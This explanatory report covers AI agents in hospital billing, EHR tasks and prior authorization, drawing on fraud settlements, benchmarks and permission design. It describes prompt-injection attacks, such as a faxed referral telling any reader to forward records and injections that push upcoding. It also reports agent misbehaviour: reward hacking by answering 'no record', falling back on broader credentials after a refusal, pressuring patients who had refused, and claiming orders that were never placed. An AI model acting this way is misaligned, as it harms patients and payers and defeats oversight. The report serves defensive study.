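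Although no coder picked 99285 for those patients, the government alleged that UCHealth knew the rule was wrong. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, this was because coding employees had repeatedly complained about the rule, patients had also complained and UCHealth had responded to them individually without changing it, and CMS reports had consistently identified UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for that code. UCHealth paid $23 million in 2024 and did not admit liability. An employee or other insider who brings such a case can share in the proceeds, and the whistleblower in this one, Timothy Sanders, received $3.91 million, according to the Justice Department's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*.

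In a more serious case, the government alleged that Vohra Wound Physicians, which treats wounds in nursing homes, had programmed its software to always bill Medicare for surgical removal of tissue, even when the doctor had done a cheaper, non-surgical procedure. Vohra and its owner agreed to pay $45 million in November 2025, again without any finding of liability (Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*). The Justice Department also alleged in its complaint that the software filled procedure notes with ready-made descriptions of what the doctor had done that did not reflect the little the doctor had entered.

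If the same model writes both the clinical note and the claim, the two will agree, and an auditor who compares them will find nothing wrong. The auditor needs evidence from a source other than the model, such as the doctor's own entries, the medication orders or a recording of the visit.

Both cases involved fixed rules that people had written. A language model may count an old depression as a current illness in one chart and not in the next, without anyone having written a rule telling it to. The defence that the software chose the code is therefore more convincing for an agent than it was for UCHealth, at least in the first weeks, because the error may be one that nobody intended or foresaw.

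The organisation chose the agent, decided which claims a person would check, and set the confidence level at which the agent could file alone. McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) argues that automation moves such decisions elsewhere without removing them. Blaming the agent becomes a weaker defence once a coder has complained or an audit has found a pattern, because it explains how the errors began but not why they continued.

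White & Case, another law firm, expects prosecutors to argue that a company with AI in its billing process "had the data to know" that its claims were wrong. Under SuperValu's reasoning, this seems too strong as a general rule, because an unread warning in a log doesn't show that anyone believed the claims were wrong. But a hospital that lets an agent file thousands of claims and never reads the agent's error reports comes close to deliberate ignorance. Keeping no logs would not make the hospital safer, because it then couldn't show that it had checked.

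The vendor's contract is unlikely to protect the provider. McGuireWoods found that many vendors make the customer solely responsible for compliance, and some require the customer to cover the vendor's losses from billing errors. In an investigation, the government could use such a clause as evidence that the provider knew the tool's limits from the start. Vendors can also be liable, because the False Claims Act covers those who cause a false claim. In *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), O'Melveny expects the government to pursue developers of AI as well as its users.

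Dr. Haddad has reason to care about this even if she never sees a bill. UCHealth's settlement released the health system and its affiliates but expressly left open the liability of individuals. A doctor who knows that the agent is exaggerating her visits and says nothing risks being held liable herself. Dr. Haddad should at least be able to look up every claim that carries her NPI.

### What a small error rate costs

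A provider must report and return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, even if the overpayment resulted from an innocent mistake. Since 2025 it can suspend that deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith. If it knowingly keeps the money, it can violate the False Claims Act, because the U.S. Code (2010) counts "the retention of any overpayment" as an obligation to the government.

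Insurers have a similar duty when they submit data to Medicare. Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over allegations that it had failed to withdraw inaccurate diagnosis codes, according to ICD10monitor's *DOJ Announces $117.7 Million Settlement to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

An agent makes it harder to tell when the deadline starts. If it detects overnight, while recording payments, that Medicare has paid twice for one visit, it is unclear whether the organisation has identified the overpayment then or only when a person reads the agent's message. The cautious course is to count from the agent's message and to send it to someone who has to act on it.

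Medicare's 2026 office rate is $95.19 for code 99213 and $135.61 for code 99214, according to a table from the American Urological Association.每 visit wrongly coded as 99214 instead of 99213 therefore adds $40.42 in excess charges. If a large practice bills Medicare for 10,000 follow-up visits a year that all merit 99213, and its agent codes 4 percent of them as 99214, the practice submits 400 wrong claims with $16,168 in excess charges. Medicare normally pays 80 percent once a patient has met the deductible, so it would lose about $12,934 and the patients about $3,234.

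| What happens next | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The practice finds the errors and refunds everyone | 400 × $40.42 | $16,168 |
| It settles at twice Medicare's loss, the ratio in UCHealth's case | 2 × $12,934 | $25,869 |
| A court finds that it acted knowingly and triples the loss | 3 × $12,934 | $38,803 |
| The court adds the minimum penalty for each claim | 400 × $14,308 | $5,723,200 |

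The penalties far exceed the rest because they depend on the number of claims, not their value. Courts can reduce penalties that are unconstitutionally excessive, and most cases settle for far less. Still, the penalties matter here because a badly configured agent would produce many small errors.

The usual measure of billing software, the share of claims that insurers accept at the first attempt, would not reveal the problem. Some vendors advertise a share of more than 98 percent. In this example the insurer would probably accept all 400 wrong claims, because 99214 is a valid code that fits a heart diagnosis. But a chart review of 50 of the 10,000 visits, chosen at random, would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one error, since 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87.

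Undercharging for other visits doesn't make up for these errors. If the agent also billed 400 complex visits at the lower rate, the practice's total income would look right, but the practice would still have sent 400 inflated claims.

Medicare's payment rates for most physicians will fall by an average of 2.31 percent in January 2027, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). An extra payment for complex visits will also become a percentage of the visit's base value, 16 percent for most clinicians and 32 percent for those in certain shared-savings programs (National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026)). When the extra payment applies, an agent that picks too high a visit code will inflate that payment too.

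### Billing products and the evidence for them

Vendors already sell agents for most of these steps. Athelas's Practice Manager, released in August 2026, checks claims against rules that staff write in plain English, drafts corrections for denied claims, and matches insurers' payments to bank deposits. Waystar and athenahealth, two other billing software companies, have comparable tools. LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management* (2026) reports that none of the three companies describes an agent that finishes correcting a denial before a person approves it. Hersh Solanki, Athelas's chief business officer, likewise describes agents drafting and staff approving. But the company's published materials don't explain what oversight applies if an agent submits a claim that nobody has reviewed.

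The results that customers report are mostly about speed and cost:

- Oxford Physical Therapy Centers, with 11 locations in Ohio and Kentucky, cut denials related to prior authorization by 13 percent in one month. It used rules that told staff to confirm the authorization before the claim went out.
- Raleigh Orthopaedic reduced its billing team's pending items by 81.5 percent in a week, by Athelas's account.
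- Lattimore Physical Therapy cut its billing costs by 75 percent while adding 35 locations, also by Athelas's account.

Oxford's figure is the most informative because the mechanism is clear. A missing authorization can cause a denial, and a simple check can prevent it. But the figure covers one month at one company with no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the software. Raleigh's figure shows that the agent emptied a queue quickly, which is good only if it decided each item correctly.

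As of September 2026, LA Times Studios found no peer-reviewed study of how agent-run billing software affects claim accuracy, denial rates or staffing. The nearest evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. In a randomized trial at UCLA, 238 outpatient physicians used one of two scribes, Nabla or DAX, or worked as usual. Nabla cut time spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Physicians using either scribe reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The trial did not test billing, but a coding agent that relies on an inaccurate note can file a false claim even if it follows every coding rule.

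The hardest result to interpret would be a rise in coding intensity, where a practice bills the same kinds of visit at higher levels. Suppose a practice billed half of its follow-up visits under code 99214 before it introduced an agent and 60 percent afterwards. An insurer will suspect that it is paying more for the same care. The practice can answer that its doctors used to choose the lower code to be safe, or didn't write down everything they had done. Either the insurer or the practice could be right, and the billing data would look the same.

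McGuireWoods recommends an audit that compares the agent's coding with the practice's earlier pattern. That would detect the rise but not explain it. A better audit would give experienced coders a random sample of notes from before and after the change, with the dates and billed codes removed. If they assign 99214 to about 60 percent of both groups, the practice used to undercharge and the insurer has little reason to complain. If they assign it to half of both groups, the agent is overcharging. If they assign it to half of the old notes and 60 percent of the new ones, the notes themselves have changed, and somebody has to ask the doctors whether they really did the additional work recorded there.

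## How reliably agents complete record and administrative tasks in tests

Researchers measure accuracy by running agents in simulated EHRs, where a wrong order harms nobody and the researchers know the right answers in advance. These tests, called benchmarks, give every model the same tasks and scoring rules. In some benchmarks, the agent only has to find information. In others, it has to change the record, for example by placing an order, and the researchers then check what the record contains.

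### Answering questions from a chart

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents only on reading records. It paired 2,931 questions of the kind clinicians ask about a single patient with real, de-identified records on a FHIR server. The average patient had about 9,000 resources, far more than the models could read at once, so the agent had to choose what to fetch. About 24 percent of the questions had no matching entry in the chart, so the right answer was "none" or zero.

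The best agent used o4-mini, a 2025 model, and answered 50 percent of the questions correctly. It could make several requests and run its own code on the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B scored between 44 and 47 percent with the same tools. When o4-mini could not run code, it scored 20 percent.

Many errors came from looking in the wrong part of the record. One agent was asked how many times a patient's ostomy output had been recorded since a certain date. It searched the Procedure resources, found nothing and answered 0. The correct answer was 68, because the hospital stored those measurements as Observation resources. Agents also missed drug names when a prescription only linked to a separate Medication resource. A false "none" in a chart summary is a serious error because nothing in the text would prompt the clinician to check it.

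Training can improve scores substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempt the questions many times and rewarded it for correct answers. Its score on 424 validation questions rose from 19.7 to 76.7 percent. GLM-5, a far larger model without this training, scored 58.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.9 percent. Early in training, Qwen3-8B mostly learned to reply that no record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. Only later did it learn to search properly, and it still didn't follow medication links consistently.

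The trained model had learned how one server with 100 patients' records stored its data. A hospital that stores its data differently would have to retest the model and probably retrain it. Knorr and colleagues consider 77 percent well below what autonomous clinical use requires.

### Changing the record

MedAgentBench, which a Stanford team released in 2025, was an early test of both reading from and writing to health records. The best of the first models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67 percent of its 300 tasks in a simulated EHR, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a later agent built on GPT-4.1 reached 91.0 percent, and 98.0 percent once its developers added a memory component. Those scores are high for an older model, but most of the tasks take a single step, such as looking up one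 laboratory value or placing one order.

Smaller models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, do worse. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three of them short written rules drawn from practice runs, without retraining them. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 48.7 to 71.3 percent on MedAgentBench. With the rules, GLM4-32B improved more on tasks that change the record, from 16.7 to 60.7 percent, than on questions, from 30.7 to 41.3 percent.

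With the rules, Qwen3-30B-A3B also finished every task without a crash or an invalid request, but 28.7 percent of its answers were wrong. In a hospital, wrong answers are often worse than crashes because they are harder to notice, although Yang and colleagues describe them as the more benign failure.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026) sets much longer tasks. The researchers adapted 100 cases from real consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the cases. The agent works on a FHIR server with 14 tools for searching the record, creating prescriptions, referrals and appointments, and writing notes. An average task takes 27 tool calls. The researchers split the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it. Software checks whether the right order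 exists in the EHR, while a language model grades most of the reasoning and the notes against a rubric.

In one sample task on Liu and colleagues' website, a patient who takes hydrocortisone for adrenal insufficiency reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to find the current doses and hormone results, judge whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, create a cardiology referral and write a plan. In the run shown there, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

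The researchers ran 12 models three times each. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed an average of 46.3 percent of tasks per run and completed 28 percent in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 31.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, averaged 29.3 percent. The best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 18.7 percent.

Errors in clinical reasoning caused about half of the failed checkpoints across the models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers examined more closely, rarely reached wrong conclusions. More often they had the right idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A doctor who reads the draft can add these, so a score of 46 percent understates how useful the agent might be under review.

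Failures to act are harder to catch by reading. In the most common one, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order in the EHR. If Dr. Haddad's agent wrote "follow-up echocardiogram ordered" without creating a ServiceRequest, the note would look right, but the booking agent would have no order to schedule.

### Prior authorization, denials and scheduling

Administrative tasks are no easier. For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built imitations of an EHR, two payer portals and a fax system after watching staff work for more than 100 hours. The 135 tasks cover prior authorization, denied claims and orders for medical equipment. The agents work from screenshots.

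Claude Opus 4.6, running with Anthropic's software for operating a computer, completed 36.3 percent of the tasks. Its completion rate was 73.3 percent for equipment orders, 38.3 percent for prior authorization, and 25.0 percent for denials and appeals. Agents often skipped downloading and attaching files. They also lost details from the EHR by the time they needed to enter them in a payer portal, even though the researchers had given them a place to keep notes.

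As with chart reading, training on the task helped. After fine-tuning on 100 of the tasks, the open model Qwen 3.5 completed 40 percent of the other 35, up 23 percentage points from before and 14 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. Because the test set was so small, the lead over Claude was only about five tasks.

The work remains difficult even when an agent uses an API and doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 MCP tools, a handbook of 1,290 documents and 75 cases. A third of the cases were prior authorization requests from the provider's side, a third were an insurer's reviews of such requests, and a third were care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and plans their support. Agents could not undo a step after submitting it.

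The best of 30 combinations of model and software, which again used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0 percent of cases, and none completed 20 percent of them on all three runs. GPT-5.5 led on prior authorization with 29.3 percent. When the researchers had one GPT-5.5 agent submit requests and another review them for the insurer, no case passed the checks on both sides. Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* lists a newer score above 28.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues had no strong human baseline, so it is hard to say how far the agents fall short of experienced staff.

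Scheduling has been studied less. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes CareConnect, a booking agent that its developers tested on 680 scenarios, including ambiguous requests and conversations over several turns. Fixed rules intercept emergencies and requests for medical advice before they reach the language model. The developers conclude that a carefully limited agent can book appointments reliably. But they wrote the scenarios themselves, and real callers may be less orderly. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can assign billing codes to a visit and file the original claim.

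### Staying within permissions

A high score is little evidence of whether an agent respects its permissions. None of these health care benchmarks gives the agent a token that lacks a scope the task requires and then scores what it does next. In PhysicianBench, each task runs on a server that holds only the relevant patient's record, so the agent can't open the wrong chart. In χ-Bench, the agent receives only the tools for its current role. Limiting tools this way is good design for a hospital, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with broader access.

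Retrieval precision, the share of fetched records that the question required, is the closest measure of whether an agent opens only the necessary records. The best agent in FHIR-AgentBench averaged 0.35. On questions about measurements and laboratory results, a simpler version averaged about 0.03, so roughly 97 of every 100 records it fetched were irrelevant. The main cause was a tool that fetched every resource of a given type. When o4-mini wrote its own narrower queries, average precision rose to 0.46, but the model found only 43 percent of the records it needed, compared with 68 percent for the best agent.

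Lee and colleagues also found that agents with all the records they needed answered better when they had fetched fewer irrelevant ones. A better search tool may therefore improve both privacy and accuracy. Scopes alone won't keep out irrelevant records, because a scope such as patient/Observation.rs covers all of the patient's measurements.

The harder equipment orders in HealthAdminBench test whether an agent stops when a document is missing or invalid. This is similar to stopping when the agent lacks authority, although a missing form is easier to recognise than a recently expired delegation.

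Scoring can also discourage caution. In χ-Bench, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on prior authorization with no handbook than with a partial one, because with the partial handbook it kept checking and refused to submit when it was uncertain. Refusing was a mistake in those cases, but developers who tuned an agent only to raise this score might remove caution that a hospital wants. In 337 failed care management runs, agents pressed patients who had refused a program, reframing the offer until the patients agreed. An evaluation that checked only for recorded consent would have counted those runs as successes.

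*BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of general business tasks, separately scores whether an agent achieves the goal, follows the required process and obeys a set of protection rules. Claude Opus 5 met all three requirements in 64.0 percent of runs. Every model broke a process or protection rule in some runs, from 4 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 83.3 percent for the small Qwen3.5-9B.

A hospital could do the same with its own test server by withholding a scope, ending Dr. Haddad's delegation halfway through a task, and adding a record for a second Mr. Pruitt. The agent would pass if it stopped and reported what was missing, and the server's log showed no attempts to get the data another way.

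### Why long tasks fail

Even a low error rate at each step produces many failures over a long task. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

Suppose the work for Mr. Pruitt takes 15 steps:

- For the summary, the agent finds Tuesday's appointment, matches the patient, fetches the relevant records and writes an accurate page.
- For the booking, it verifies the caller, reads the order, chooses the visit type, books a slot and sends the right instructions.
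- For the insurer, it checks coverage, completes the authorization form, attaches the right documents, records the reply, codes the visit and files the claim.

| Success at each step | Summary (4 steps) | Booking (5 steps) | Insurer (6 steps) | All 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 20.6% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 86.0% |
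| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.5% |

An agent that completes each of 15 steps correctly 95 percent of the time would make at least one mistake for more than half of patients. To complete all 15 correctly for 99 percent of patients, it would need a success rate of about 99.93 percent per step.

Real steps are not independent, so the formula can underestimate how many tasks an agent completes. In HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 passed 82.8 percent of subtasks, and each task had about 12.6 subtasks on average. The formula predicts that it would complete 0.828¹²·⁶, or about 9 percent, of the tasks, but it completed 36 of 135, or 27 percent. Its failures clustered in difficult tasks, which left more of the others free of errors. Differences in task length probably explain part of the gap too.

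The formula can also overestimate the success rate if the hospital measures each step in a short test and then runs the agent for hours. When Chen and colleagues had agents work through 25 cases in one session, the average success rate fell to 3.8 percent. The agents opened many cases at once (a median of 21 in the sessions the researchers inspected) and left most unfinished. In the prior authorization sessions, neither of the two agents tested submitted any requests. Starting a new session for each patient avoids much of this problem.

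Any mistake means the task has failed, but an early mistake does more damage. If the agent chooses the wrong Mr. Pruitt, for example, it may then handle the booking, request and billing correctly for the wrong man.

If a check finds and corrects a share c of the errors at a step, the step's success rate rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 95 percent and a check that corrects 80 percent of errors, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and all 15 succeed for 86 percent of patients instead of 46 percent. If the hospital can check only five of the steps, all 15 succeed for about 57 percent of patients.

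Running the same agent again may not catch its mistakes, because it can fail the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-5.5 tended to do this on PhysicianBench. At least one of its three runs succeeded on 57.4 percent of tasks, compared with about 85 percent if the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task. A scheduling rule on the server, or a clerk who compares the form with the order, is more likely than another run to catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

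### Deciding what may run without review

Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43 percent of a set of ordinary office tasks in 2024, and that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent in 2026. Claude Fable 5 still took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9 percent of tasks. PhysicianBench's published results only cover models up to spring 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

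Newer models still fail many health care tasks. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 75 tasks that include searching records, finding errors in EHR data and interpreting medical images. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 50.7 percent. Many of the tasks involve scans or tissue samples, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would book appointments, but exhaustive checks of EHR data were among the hardest tasks.

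A low score is a good reason for a hospital to keep a person in charge of an action until a newer model does better on a similar test. On present evidence, an agent should not submit prior authorization requests or clinical orders without review. A high score is a weaker reason to remove review, because the test uses another institution's records and counts all failures equally. An incomplete note fails a PhysicianBench task just as a wrong dose does, although only the wrong dose is likely to hurt the patient.

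The hospital also has to consider how many tasks the agent handles and how easily staff can reverse a mistake. An agent that books 200 appointments a day with 99 percent accuracy makes about two mistakes a day. That may be acceptable for routine follow-up visits, where the patient gets a confirmation and can call to correct a mistake. The same error rate would be much harder to accept for cancelling scans or submitting forms that nobody can withdraw.

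The best evidence of how reliably an agent performs a particular action is a test on the hospital's own past cases, with the same model, tools and permissions the agent will use in practice. If 300 randomly chosen bookings produce no errors, the hospital can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 bookings without an error. The hospital would have to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

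## What can go wrong when one agent holds both kinds of permission

Two narrow permissions can be unsafe together when one lets an agent read information and the other lets it send information. Dr. Haddad's delegated token lets the agent read Mr. Pruitt's chart but not send anything outside the hospital. The agent's own credentials let it text patients, submit insurance forms and file claims, but give it little access to the chart. If the same language model does both jobs, what it read with the first permission may still be in its context when it uses the second.

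Neither access check covers that step. The FHIR server checks whether the agent may read a scan report for Dr. Haddad, and the clearinghouse checks whether a claim comes from a registered submitter. Between those checks, the information moves inside the model, where scopes don't apply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than a task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. Most deployments don't yet have a satisfactory answer. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined.

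### Hardy's confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing file.

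Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to change that file, but the user did not.

Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence for the directory. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for "switching hats", which let a program choose between the two. That solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

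A program like this is now called a confused deputy. The clinical agent also has two sources of authority. It has a further weakness because a language model takes in its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, whereas the compiler's instructions were fixed in its code.

### Using the wrong credential

Suppose the insurer wants Mr. Pruitt's last scan report before it approves the next scan. The agent should fetch the report with its own credentials, which cover a short list of documents for payment tasks. But Dr. Haddad's token is still valid, and the agent uses it instead. The EHR returns the report and records that the agent read it on Dr. Haddad's behalf, although she had nothing to do with the request. Since the EHR raises no error, nobody has a reason to check which credentials the agent used.

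If the agent makes the opposite mistake and prepares a summary with its own credentials, the EHR no longer checks what Dr. Haddad is allowed to see. An agent that works for six cardiologists also holds six delegated tokens, and it can use the wrong doctor's token.

The hospital can prevent these mistakes by having conventional code around the model tie each tool to one credential, so that the model never chooses which to use. The summary tool would always use the requesting clinician's token, and the claims tool would always use the agent's own. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, requires the same separation between an agent's own rights and the rights it exercises for someone else.

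### Falling back on broader access

Suppose Mr. Pruitt moves to another cardiologist and Dr. Haddad loses access to his chart. Her agent still has him on its list and requests his newest scan report with her token. The server rejects the request. The agent tries again with its own credentials, which allow access to scan reports for prior authorization, and succeeds. Dr. Haddad then reads a report she no longer has permission to see.

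To a developer, this can look like good error handling. A capable agent is supposed to try another route when one fails, but here the refusal was the limit doing its job. A delegated permission is an intersection of several limits, and the fallback turns it into a union:

access with fallback = delegated permission ∪ agent's own permission

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to carry out a user's command on a resource the user isn't allowed to access. How often clinical agents do this is unknown because the health care benchmarks don't test for it.

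The hospital should treat a refusal as final for that task and send it to a person. It also needs to handle permissions that change while the agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a revocation must interrupt a running agent, because a check at the start of the task would miss it.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a stricter rule under which an agent never acts without a user's delegation. It can open a resource only while a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open that resource, and only within the scope of its current session. When the delegation lapses, the agent has no permissions of its own to use instead. But the booking agent would then need a human delegator too, perhaps the head of scheduling, and could stop booking when that person left the hospital.

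### Carrying chart data into a form

The insurer's form has a box for other relevant history. The agent read the whole chart on Monday, so it writes that Mr. Pruitt was once treated for depression. It had permission to read the chart and to send the form, but the insurer didn't need the information, and the hospital can't take it back.

The agent can make the same mistake in a text message or an appointment note. This can happen without an attack, because a model that writes thorough messages will tend to include the information it has. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure among general-purpose agents, with no attacker involved. A monitor that checked delegated permissions missed the harm because the agent caused it through an action it was allowed to take.

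### Acting on planted instructions

Anyone who can send the hospital a referral, a fax or a portal message can try to give its agent instructions. Suppose a faxed referral for Mr. Pruitt contains an instruction for any software that reads it to forward his records. An agent with only Dr. Haddad's read permission could at worst write a misleading summary, but one that can also send documents might forward the records. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls this a confused deputy as well, because the attacker uses the agent's authority without logging in.

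Prompt injections easily mislead language models that give medical advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, they succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with commercial models. *MPIB* (2026) extends this testing to 9,697 cases, including some where the injection is in a retrieved document. Both studies tested models that produce text, so they don't show what an agent with tools would do.

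In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could act in a simulated hospital, where one agent had access to all 22 tools for records, test results, prescriptions and billing. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary request and hid the attack in material it came across while working, such as a tool's output or description. Across eight combinations of model and software, attack success rates ranged from 16.6 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, to 62.1 percent, for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

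Attacks in the "High-Cost Billing" category succeeded at least 11.1 percent of the time against every agent and 88.9 percent of the time against the worst. Attacks that sought unnecessary personal information never succeeded against three of the eight agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that models miss the costly choices because each one looks clinically defensible. Attacks that asked for an absurd number of tests, which is easier to recognise as wrong, never succeeded against five agents.

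A more capable model was not always safer. GPT-5.4 completed 73.8 percent of ordinary billing tasks, compared with 54.2 percent for GPT-5.2, but attacks meant to make the agent bill under too high a code succeeded 20.8 percent of the time against each model. An automated system had refined the attacks on another agent beforehand, so these success rates reflect a skilled attacker, and an ordinary fax is far less dangerous.

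*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) comes closest to testing whether separation helps. The test application writes medical reports, some of which include a Covid-19 diagnosis. In the original version, one agent had all the data and every tool. Kearns rebuilt it with separate agents for finding the patient, comparing X-rays and writing the report. Each agent received only the data and tools for its own step, and software blocked any tool call not on that agent's list.

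Kearns ran 40 attacks against both versions with each of five small, inexpensive models:

| Attacker's goal | Trials per version | Success against one agent | Success against separated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved X-ray records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
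| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The redesign stopped nearly all attacks that required access to something outside the agent's task. Patient records leaked in seven trials with the original version and in none with the new one. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still attempted the forbidden call and the software blocked it, so the improvement didn't depend on the model making better decisions.

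Changing the diagnosis required no extra tool or data, and it worked almost as well as before through free-text fields. A planted note that makes a visit sound more complicated could mislead a billing agent in the same way.

Kearns changed several things at once, including how the application built its prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from separating the agents. Kearns also sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Larger models might do better.

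### Keeping one agent or using two

A hospital can respond to these four failures in several ways, which it can also combine:

| Design | Wrong credential | Fallback | Unneeded chart data | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that switches credentials | Prevents, if the model doesn't choose | Prevents, if a refusal ends the task | Misses | Misses |
| Two agents and a narrow message | Prevents mix-ups between the two | Prevents | Blocks free text | Limits the damage |
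| A policy service | Catches | Catches | Catches what its rules describe | Blocks forbidden calls |
| Labels on the data | Doesn't address | Doesn't address | Blocks copying | Stops outside text from choosing a recipient |

Switching credentials is the easiest option to implement. The hospital needs a fixed list that matches tools to credentials, and a rule that the agent ends the task if a request is refused. This is the same approach as Tymshare's "hats". However, the chart is still in the model's context when the agent starts on the insurance form.

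With two agents, a clinical agent reads the chart with Dr. Haddad's token, and an office agent books and bills under its own credentials. They share no context. For a booking, the clinical agent can pass on only a form like this:

```json
{
  "task": "book_follow_up",
  "patient": "pruitt-4471",
  "order": "echo-order-2208",
  "visit_type": "standard_echocardiogram",
  "earliest": "2027-05-25",
  "latest": "2027-06-22"
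}
```

Software rejects anything that doesn't fit these fields, including a remark about depression. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (2025) describes an appointment agent with a similarly restrictive form, in which the action must be "create", "update", "cancel" or "lookup". A planted instruction may still fool the clinical agent, but that agent can't send anything outside the hospital. The office agent can't open the chart, though a malicious portal message may fool it.

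Prior authorization is harder to fit into a form because the insurer requires documents. The clinical agent can give the scan report's identifier, and an ordinary program can attach the file without showing it to the office agent.

Data in a fixed format can still be false. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that turn industrial documents into structured data for uses such as customs and procurement. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 65.1 percent of 3,000 trials. Attempts to falsify the output succeeded most often, at 74 to 97 percent depending on the task. No comparable test covers medical forms, but a false visit type in the right format would also pass a format check.

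Zhou and Zhang point out that even a one-word message can do harm. If the office agent asks whether Dr. Haddad has approved the release of a document, a false "yes" from the clinical agent could lead the office agent to send the document to the wrong company. The approval therefore has to come directly from Dr. Haddad.

In Kearns's test, the separated version cost at most 20 percent more per report for four of the five models, and reports took about 5 to 72 seconds longer. That delay doesn't matter for overnight work, but it is too long for a patient waiting on the phone. The hospital also has to design and maintain a form for every kind of task that passes between the agents.

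### Errors in the handover

One objection to giving the two kinds of permission to separate agents is that this only moves the errors. If the clinical agent enters the wrong visit type, the office agent can't check the chart to catch the mistake. It will probably accept what it receives, since language models tend to treat output from earlier agents as reliable, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) quotes online discussions of triage, scheduling and billing agents in which one faulty component leaves the doctor without usable information. These posts show that people worry about such failures but don't measure how often they happen.

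In five of 200 pairs of trials, Kearns found that the attack failed against the single agent but succeeded against the separated ones. Four of those five attacks aimed to change the diagnosis. Each attack ran only once per model and version, so the difference may be due to chance.

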